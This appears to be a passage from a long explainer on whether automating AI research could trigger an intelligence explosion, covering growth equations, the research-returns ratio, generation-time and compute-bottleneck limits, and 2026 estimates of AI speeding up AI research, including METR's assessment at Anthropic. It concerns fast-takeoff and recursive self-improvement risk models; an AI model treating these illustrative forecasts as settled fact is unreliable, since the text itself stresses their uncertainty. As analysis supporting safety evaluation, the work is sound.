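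This loop needs no new hardware, so it can turn much faster than one that has to wait for a chip factory.

The AI research workforce could also be enormous. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of words, in a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. At that rate, a day's tokens would supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ only thousands of human ones. The paper allows for a tenfold error either way and assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as present ones.

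A huge workforce would speed up research at first, but it might then use up the easy ideas and slow down again.

### When does growth run to infinity?

The simplest equation for the loop is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

where $A$ is the quality of AI software, $dA/dt$ is how fast it is improving, and $k$ sets the overall pace. The exponent $p$ determines how much better software speeds up further improvement. If $p$ is 1, doubling $A$ doubles the rate of improvement. If $p$ is 2, doubling $A$ quadruples it. Each doubling takes $2^{1-p}$ times as long as the one before.

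If $A$ and $k$ both start at 1 and time runs in years, the doublings take:

| $p$ | First doubling | Second | Third | What happens in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.83 years | 1.17 years | 1.66 years | Growth continues, but ever more slowly in percentage terms |
| 1 | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | Exponential growth at a steady rate |
| 2 | 0.50 years | 0.25 years | 0.125 years | $A$ is infinite after one year |

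With $p$ at 2, the first doubling takes half a year, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. These infinitely many doublings take exactly one year in total, when the equation's value becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this point a singularity. Any $p$ above 1 leads to one, but it may take much longer. With $p$ at 1.1, it takes ten years.

### Researchers, ideas and the ratio r

To find out what $p$ might be, modellers borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in the whole economy:

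$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $E$ is the amount of research labour, and doubling it multiplies the rate of progress by $2^\lambda$. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With the same researchers, each doubling of $A$ divides the percentage growth rate by $2^\beta$.

Now suppose AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $E$ rises in proportion to $A$. Putting that into Jones's equation gives

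$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant. This is the simple equation again, with $p = 1+\lambda-\beta$. Growth explodes if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, or in other words if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1. If $r$ is below 1, AI goes on improving AI but progress gradually fades.

Researchers can estimate $r$ from history. When software improves at a steady percentage rate, the growth in research effort must be just making up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case

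$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of software quality}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

so if software quality doubled six times while research effort doubled four times, $r$ would be 1.5.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates $r$ for three branches of AI, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is about 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both include values below 1, and one extends down to 0.38.

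The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. Language models use residual connections, a technique that drew heavily on work in computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind them. Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power. They put annual growth at 0.85 for staff, 1.3 for computing power and 1.1 for software efficiency, all as continuous rates. If computing power counts for two thirds of effort and staff for one third, effort grew at 1.15, and $r$ is about 0.96.

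That would mean no explosion, but OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where effort has probably grown more slowly. Counting university research would raise $r$. The estimate could just as plausibly be too high, since some gains that researchers credit to better software may have come from the rapid growth in computing power. The evidence makes an $r$ above 1 believable but doesn't come close to establishing it.

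### Are more researchers as good as better ones?

The step from $A$ to $E$ equates progress with growth in the number of equally good researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill also doubt that infinite copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would achieve much.

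The standard calculation could underestimate the speed of a takeoff as well as overestimate it. It assumes that a developer uses every improvement to run more copies of the AI. The developer could instead build a more capable system, which might make discoveries that no number of weaker ones could. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the standard calculation a model of a "labour explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound.

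Cunningham and colleagues avoid assuming that effort rises in step with software quality. They multiply three links together:

$$r \times \frac{\%\text{ change in research effort}}{\%\text{ change in AI capability}} \times \frac{\%\text{ change in AI capability}}{\%\text{ change in software efficiency}} > 1$$

Chan and colleagues in effect set the last two links to 1. With their average estimates, $r$ is about 1.39, so acceleration would sustain itself only if those two links multiplied to more than 0.72. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the product of all the links is still below 1 but has probably been rising.

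### From an exponent to a date

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. When software quality doubles, the larger workforce makes research about 2.64 times as productive, but harder problems divide the percentage growth rate by about 2.01. Progress is therefore 1.31 times as fast, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last.

For the starting pace they use an estimate that software improvements double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. Li and colleagues work out when the equation would then reach infinity. If 4.5 months describes the growth rate at the first instant, that rate is

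$$g = \frac{\ln 2}{4.5} \approx 0.154 \text{ per month}$$

and the equation reaches infinity after

$$T^* = \frac{1}{(\lambda-\beta)\,g} = \frac{1}{0.39 \times 0.154} \approx 16.65 \text{ months}$$

However, growth accelerates from the start, so the first doubling takes only 3.94 months. If the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinity after 19.00 months instead.

Both periods begin when AI has taken over all AI research, not today. The calculation also assumes that software is improving at today's pace at that point. A sudden gain of millions of researchers could make the real starting pace faster, but a shortage of computing power could make it slower. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs, or 2.5-fold for the largest ones, up to tenfold. With the same $\lambda$ and $\beta$, the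 calculation would reach infinity after 34 months if software starts out improving 2.5-fold a year, and after 13 months if it starts out improving tenfold.

A smaller gap between $\lambda$ and $\beta$ makes far more difference. In the following table $\lambda$ stays at 1.40 while $\beta$ rises, and the starting growth rate is 0.154 a month:

| $\beta$ | $\lambda-\beta$ | $r$ | Each doubling takes | Time to infinity |
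|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.39 | 1.39 | 76% as long as the last | 17 months |
| 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.17 | 87% | 2.7 years |
| 1.30 | 0.10 | 1.08 | 93% | 5.4 years |
| 1.35 | 0.05 | 1.04 | 97% | 10.8 years |
| 1.39 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 99% | 54 years |
| 1.40 | 0 | 1.00 | exactly as long | never |

Every row except the last meets the condition for an explosion. One of these explosions would take less time than an undergraduate degree, and another would take most of a working life.

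History also tells us less about the gap than about the ratio. Steady growth fixes $r$, but many pairs of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ give the same $r$. Jones took $\lambda$ to be at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work, whereas the average here is 1.40. If $\lambda$ were 1 and $r$ stayed at 1.39, $\beta$ would be 0.72 and the infinity would come after about 23 months. (Li and colleagues also study how chance would spread the date out, but they offer all these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.)

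### Nobody expects an infinite AI

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues noted a month before that date that the population was still finite.

Modellers of AI also expect their equations to fail before growth becomes infinite. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware can run only so fast. Ho and Whitfill add that infinitely many copies of Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, since they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. Jones designed his equation for an economy in which research inputs grow by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion could multiply them many times over in a year.

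In the 19-month version, after about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start and $A$ has risen roughly 370-fold. A year's progress at the original pace would then take about five weeks. If the equation held until then, the world would already have had a fast takeoff in AI software, even if the equation failed the next day.

Some measures could even reach infinity. For example, if we rated a system by the average time between its mistakes on a certain kind of task, its rating would be infinite if it stopped making mistakes. But it would only have reached 100% accuracy on those tasks, and it might still be poor at everything else.

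### Why generation time matters

The equations so far assume that every tiny improvement starts helping with research immediately. In practice, a company has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put the system to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time" and shows that accounting for it changes the mathematics.

Take the earlier case in which $p$ is 2 and $A$ becomes infinite after one year. Now let improvements take effect only once a year, when the company adds $A^2$ to $A$. Starting from 1, the yearly values are

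$$1,\ 2,\ 6,\ 42,\ 1{,}806,\ 3{,}263{,}442$$

When the smooth equation reaches infinity, the one with yearly steps reaches 2. The stepped equation stays finite at every date, because each step adds a finite amount and only a finite number of steps come before any given year. It still grows faster than any exponential.

Ord's theorem states exactly what a singularity needs. If $T_n$ is the length of round $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ is the improvement it brings, $A$ reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

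$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

A singularity requires rounds of improvement to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the improvements must add up without limit. If the rounds take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total length has no limit, so there is no singularity however much each round adds. If each round takes half as long as the last, a singularity follows even if every round adds the same small amount.

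Ord illustrates this with an example from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. In 1985 Solomonoff imagined AI researchers taking over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

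Suppose, though, that no round can take less than three months, which is about how long a large training run takes today.

| Doublings completed | Speed | Without a minimum | With a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 years | 2 years |
| 4 | 16 times | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.88 years | 4 years |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 3.996 years | 5.25 years |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 3.999996 years | 7.75 years |
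| Infinitely many | infinite | 4 years | never |

The minimum removes the singularity, but growth still reaches 16-fold a year, up from about 41% a year at the beginning. From then on, growth would be exponential if each round kept doubling the speed, and faster than exponential if each round brought a larger gain than the last.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it. With $r$ at 1.39 and a three-month delay, $A$ never becomes infinite, but in the long run the total number of doublings grows by about 39% every three months.

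Ord thinks the time each round of AI improvement takes will probably hit a minimum. A round can take seconds when a system rewrites the software tools it works through, but these changes affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research and would soon stop producing gains. Improving the first stage of training takes months, and inventing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades. If an explosion happens, he expects it to begin with AI shortening the rounds, which would make growth accelerate. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth might settle into a very fast exponential and later level off.

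Ord's result also affects what people should measure, because growth that speeds up every month can look like an approaching singularity even when the equation behind it has none. For example, if a company reported growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and that pattern lasted a year, capability would rise about 310-fold without reaching a singularity. Ord suggests governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

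### Retraining and shared improvements

AI companies currently improve a model's basic abilities mostly by training a new one, and Chan and colleagues note that this can take three months or more. But *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that more efficient algorithms could make training runs and experiments progressively shorter. If training became 100 times as efficient, a company could repeat a 90-day run in less than a day.

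But the company would then have to choose between using the gain to train an equally good model in a day and using it to train a much better one over another 90 days. Shortening every round leaves less computing power for making each new model better. Companies can avoid some retraining from scratch by giving an existing model further training or better tools, but nobody knows how much improvement this can produce.

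*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits further acceleration. It also finds that if companies share their improvements, the industry's progress can feed on itself even though no single company's would, so studying one company at a time could miss this effect.

### Can AI researchers do without more chips?

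AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments. If 20 million AI researchers had to share the chips that 2,000 people used before, each would get a ten-thousandth as much computing power.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which effort is

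$$F = K^{2/3}L^{1/3}$$

where $K$ is computing power for experiments and $L$ is labour. Doubling labour alone then raises effort by only 26%. Since AI would be adding labour but no chips, $r$ falls to a third of its earlier value, and estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.63. With Chan and colleagues' $\lambda$ and $\beta$, each doubling would take 46% longer than the last. Doublings of 4.5, 6.6 and 9.6 months are a fizzle.

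In that formula, enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. Economists often use another formula in which it can't:

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is negative, the two inputs are complements, like cooks and ovens. Ten thousand cooks with one oven won't bake much more bread than ten. Even if an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers made $L$ infinite today, with $K$ fixed, effort would rise to at most $2^{-1/\rho}$ times its starting level. With $\rho$ at −0.2, the limit is 32-fold, which agrees with the figure of about 30 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*.

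The limit depends heavily on $\rho$. It is 1,024-fold when $\rho$ is −0.1 but only twofold when $\rho$ is −1, and nobody has a good estimate of $\rho$ for AI research. Even a 30-fold increase could bring years of progress in a few months before harder problems slowed it down, so a shortage of chips could prevent an endless explosion and still allow a fast takeoff.

Better software also lets researchers run experiments with less computing power, but this doesn't ease the shortage if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, because better software makes those runs effectively larger too. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data would rule out an explosion from software alone if experiments do have to grow this way, but it is unclear whether they do. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might improve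 those predictions.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software. If so, and if the number of chips stayed constant, software would have to improve twice as fast as it does now just to keep overall progress at its present pace.

### What if AI can't do all the research?

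The condition on $r$ assumes that AI does all the research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where experts disagreed about whether that will happen. AI might write the code and run the experiments while people still had to choose new research directions. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, research would go at most ten times as fast. Or people might keep discovering new kinds of work that only they could do, so that research could go very fast and still need them.

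Participants who expected fast progress and those who were sceptical could both explain the same evidence. The first group thought that better AI would soon overcome each remaining obstacle. The sceptics thought that AI had been automating the easy tasks and would run into the hard ones.

A similar problem can arise inside the software. Suppose a training process has two parts that each use half of the computing power. If AI makes one part a thousand times as efficient but can't improve the other, the whole process still uses about half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress is rapid until the part that AI can't improve accounts for nearly all the computing power used.

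### How much room is there for improvement?

Progress must eventually slow as software approaches the limit of what a given chip can do. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level code running on a chip already uses 50% of its capacity, nobody can improve that code more than twofold.

Even with $r$ above 1, progress can therefore speed up greatly only if software can improve a lot before reaching its limit. With $\lambda-\beta$ at 0.39, the speed of progress rises as $A^{0.39}$. If software could become only ten times better, progress would never go more than about 2.5 times as fast as at the start. If it could become a thousand times better, progress could go about 15 times as fast.

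Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could level off well before anything like perfect intelligence. A system might reach the best that a neural network can do, or run out of data on subjects people rarely write about. An explosion could also stall because of some weakness in the AI that began it, so two explosions with different starting points might end at very different levels.

### When software and chips improve each other

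Better hardware and more research funding could help software progress sustain an explosion. In a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) treat research as a network of sectors in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. Better AI can design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. The extra output also pays for more research.

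Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of improvement by 0.7% in software and 0.4% in chips, and a 1% improvement in chips raises it by 0.7% in chips and 0.4% in software. If only one sector improved, its percentage growth would slow over time, since 0.7 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1% together, the rate of improvement in each rises by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1%, so the equation for the pair has a $p$ of 1.1 and growth explodes.

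For any number of sectors, the strengths of these links form a table, or matrix:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

Growth explodes if the largest eigenvalue of $M$, which measures the combined strength of all the links, is above 1. Here it is 1.1, so feedback between sectors can overcome diminishing returns that would stop each sector on its own.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research, along with just 5% of the work in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. Tasks that were hard to automate didn't prevent it, provided automation spread fast enough, but much of what sceptics dispute is whether it would. Ord's theorem applies here too, since chip companies can't keep cutting the time it takes to design, build and equip a factory towards zero.

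Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that software feedback alone could sustain accelerating progress. It gives about 65% for feedback through better chip designs and technology, and about 80% for feedback through making more chips. The loops that seem most likely to keep accelerating also take the longest to complete. If software feedback died out, the other loops could still produce an intelligence explosion, but it would probably take years rather than the months that software might have needed.

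## How much is AI speeding up AI research in 2026?

The growth equations describe what would happen once AI did all the research. No AI company has automated all its research yet, but researchers already give much of their work to AI, so it should be possible to measure whether progress has sped up.

Researchers' output is an imperfect measure of how much AI is speeding up their work. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to do. OpenAI's staff were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expected a smaller increase in overall progress.

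### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, has made the most thorough outside attempt to measure the speedup. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

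METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. For the assessment, METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff.

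Readers can't check most of the case for this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed a possible conflict of interest, since one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

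Even publishing the redacted evidence might not have ended the argument. METR writes that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure what to make of it.

Anthropic's earlier public statement, in August, was more cautious and described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

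### What the index measures

The main number that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. That index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because models go from failing nearly every question to answering nearly all of them.

The index treats each benchmark as an exam with its own difficulty. A model of capability $C$ should score

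$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $D$ is the difficulty of the benchmark and $a$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values of $C$, $D$ and $a$ that best fit all the known results at once. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 can then share a scale even if they never took the same exam, as long as other models link the exams they did take.

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

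The estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison misleading.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, when Anthropic's Mythos arrived, and otherwise no change of pace. Recent internal models make that view hard to maintain, and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

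Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturated, meaning its models already get nearly everything right. In the formula, a rise from 95% to 97% counts for almost seven times as much as a rise from 50% to 52%. A few questions with wrong answer keys could therefore noticeably change the result.

AI progress has sped up this much before. Epoch AI found that its own index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, about when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls after that change, and the recent doubling is in addition to the 2024 speedup. But the 2024 speedup shows that progress can almost double because developers find a better way to train models, even when AI can do far less of the research than it can now.

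METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that the cause isn't faster growth in training compute, the computing power used for training runs. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If progress is now twice as fast, the simplest reading of the 80% is that AI's help alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast.

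### Twelve times faster at what?

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains in their own work. In informal polls on the company's Slack, they picked emoji to show how much the latest model sped them up, and by October 2026 the reported figure had reached 12x. A twelvefold gain for each researcher could still mean a twofold gain for the company.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Models improve partly because companies find better algorithms and partly because they train with more computing power. Faster researchers help only with the algorithms, and even there they have to test their ideas, which takes computing power too. In the simplest version of her model, labour and experiments matter equally:

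$$\text{overall pace} = (1-w) + w\sqrt{L \times K}$$

Here $L$ is the uplift to researchers' labour, $K$ is computing power for experiments relative to its old trend, and $w$ is the share of progress that used to come from better algorithms. Everything is relative to the pace before AI helped much, so the overall pace is 1 when $L$ and $K$ are both 1.

If $K$ stays at 1, the uplift that researchers need is far larger than the change in overall progress:

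| Overall pace | Labour uplift needed if algorithms gave two thirds of progress | If they gave half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 2.1x | 2.6x |
| 1.4x | 2.6x | 3.2x |
| 2x | 6.3x | 9x |
| 3x | 16x | 25x |

With a 12x uplift, algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress is 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast.

That is the initial effect, but researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner, so they need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra guesses that doubling overall progress now requires a labour uplift of about 10x, though she says the figure could be substantially higher or lower. She finds it striking that this is so close to what Anthropic's staff report. A 10x uplift would be like giving every researcher ten working days for each calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't achieve the same thing, because ten people rarely get ten times as much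 done as one.

Cotra also concludes that Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The policy counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. In its IPO documents, Anthropic had said only that it might be about to reach that point.

The match with the Slack polls only weakly supports any of this. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In May, it also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. The survey's sample was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

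People may also be thinking of only part of their job when they answer. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and AI makes that half twelve times as fast, the whole week's work gets only about 1.8 times as fast.

### More computing power for experiments

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) takes back much of his earlier post endorsing METR's findings. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training runs, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to give them more chips to test their ideas, and Tadepalli thinks it would be "crazy" for Anthropic not to have done so.

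He quantifies this with a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which weights labour at 0.55 and experiments at 0.45. If Anthropic now has twice as much computing power for experiments as the old trend would have given it, algorithms improve $2^{0.45}$, or about 1.37, times as fast. If two thirds of progress comes from algorithms, overall progress is 1.24 times as fast, before counting extra help from AI. In Cotra's simpler formula, doubling $K$ halves the labour uplift needed for any given pace, so twofold progress would initially require an uplift of 3.1x to 4.5x instead of 6.3x to 9x.

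In a second post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once experiments are included. His case rests mostly on what a sensible company would do, and METR saw internal evidence that he hasn't. But METR's public argument that computing power isn't the cause concerns training runs, so his objection stands until someone publishes figures for experiments.

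Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips because AI had made them more productive, AI indirectly caused the extra progress. The distinction between direct and indirect effects matters a good deal for a takeoff driven by software alone, which has to work without more chips.

Tadepalli's claim also affects what METR's result shows about bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labour has already roughly doubled progress while computing power grew at its usual rate, which rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of experiments will hold research back. If Tadepalli is right, computing power for experiments didn't grow at its usual rate, and the result rules out much less. Davidson still thinks that such a shortage could appear later.

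Tadepalli sees Google's recovery as further evidence that help from AI is not yet determining which company leads. Google's newest Gemini models have caught up with the public models from OpenAI and Anthropic, even though its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. But he accepts that Google may still be behind on internal models, which are the ones companies use for research.

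### What would researchers give up?

Tadepalli also objects that a very large labour uplift has consequences few people would accept. In his first post on METR's findings, he used a figure of 7x, which in Greenblatt's model was enough to make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. He later worked out what a company should be willing to sacrifice for a speedup that large.

With Greenblatt's weights, a labour speedup of $s$ is worth as much as multiplying computing power for experiments by $s^{0.55/0.45}$. When $s$ is 7, that is nearly 11 times as much, so a company should prefer to lose 91% of this computing power than to lose the AI. Tadepalli's figure for staff is 98%. It fits a rule that making everyone $s$ times as fast is worth having $s^2$ times as many people, since large teams get in their own way. The same rules give these trades for other speedups:

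| Labour speedup | Experimental computing power worth giving up | Researchers worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 27% | 41% |
| 2x | 57% | 75% |
| 7x | 91% | 98% |
| 12x | 95% | 99% |

Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject the trades that a 7x gain implies. He suggests that they overestimate because the question asks for a multiple, and doubts that people who say "12x" would also say they had become 1,100% more productive. He wrote his review of METR's assessment in eight hours, and it would probably have taken a full working week without AI. He might be tempted to report a fivefold gain himself, though he knows that most of his work didn't speed up that much.

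Tadepalli reports that in a survey OpenAI published on 18 November, the median OpenAI researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the most advanced AI instead of GPT-5.2. Both answers imply a labour speedup of about 1.3x. In Greenblatt's model, that makes overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger, but not by much.

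The survey compared new AI with older AI. GPT-5.2 appeared around the end of 2025 and was already useful, so the 1.3x figure leaves out whatever help researchers were getting from it. This weakens Tadepalli's argument less than it might seem, because METR's question is also about what has changed since late 2025. A more serious problem is that the answers come from a different company, where AI may help less. It is also not obviously easier for researchers to guess how many colleagues they would trade for a better model than to guess how much faster they work.

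The 98% figure isn't absurd in itself, either. The Automated Coder milestone is based on a similar trade, but with software engineers instead of researchers. If Anthropic really would give up that many researchers to keep its AI, it has gone a long way towards automating research.

These estimates put AI's overall speedup of AI research at about 1.1x to 1.8x. METR's higher figure deserves more weight than one converted from another company's survey, because METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data. But METR calls its 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Greenblatt, who has thought carefully about these models, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

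### What AI still can't do

Even the highest of these estimates is for people working with AI rather than AI working alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

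AI's weak point seems to be research taste. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

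A July 2026 study by Kapoor and colleagues fits this pattern. AI agents attempted the questions of two unpublished papers, and the authors rejected both results. Using unpublished papers was a good idea because a model can't have learned the answers in training. But two papers are a very small sample, and several more capable models, including Mythos 5.2, have appeared since.

### When the tasks run out

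Before METR went inside Anthropic, it was best known for measuring progress in hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a task can be, judged by how long it takes a skilled person, before a model fails half the time. (The model itself may finish much sooner.) Understanding AI, a newsletter, lists some of the results:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
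|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. This is independent evidence that progress sped up, though again only on tasks with clear answers. It is consistent with another analysis by Epoch AI, which found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models.

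The method needs tasks that the model fails. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

where $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $k$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the model succeeds half the time.

Suppose the ten longest tasks in the collection each take a person 16 hours, and a model solves eight of them. With $k$ at 1, its horizon is 64 hours. If it solves one more, the horizon rises to 144 hours. If it still solves eight but $k$ is ½, the horizon is 256 hours. All three horizons are longer than any task in the collection, so the estimate depends on a single success or on the assumed shape of the curve at lengths nobody has tested.

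In June, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do, but could not find one without more hard tasks. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), warns that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Longer tasks would help, but someone has to write them and measure how long they take people to complete. Timing a person on a month-long task takes a month, and METR would want to time several people on each task. By comparison, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 five months apart.

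## Would automated AI research soon yield superintelligence in every field?

METR's evidence of faster progress concerns AI research, and a company could automate all of that research without its AI becoming a good lawyer or chemist. Going from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) means going from one field to virtually all of them. Tadepalli thinks people who disagree about superintelligence disagree mostly about this step, and he points out that METR's findings provide no evidence about it.

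### Why the step could be quick

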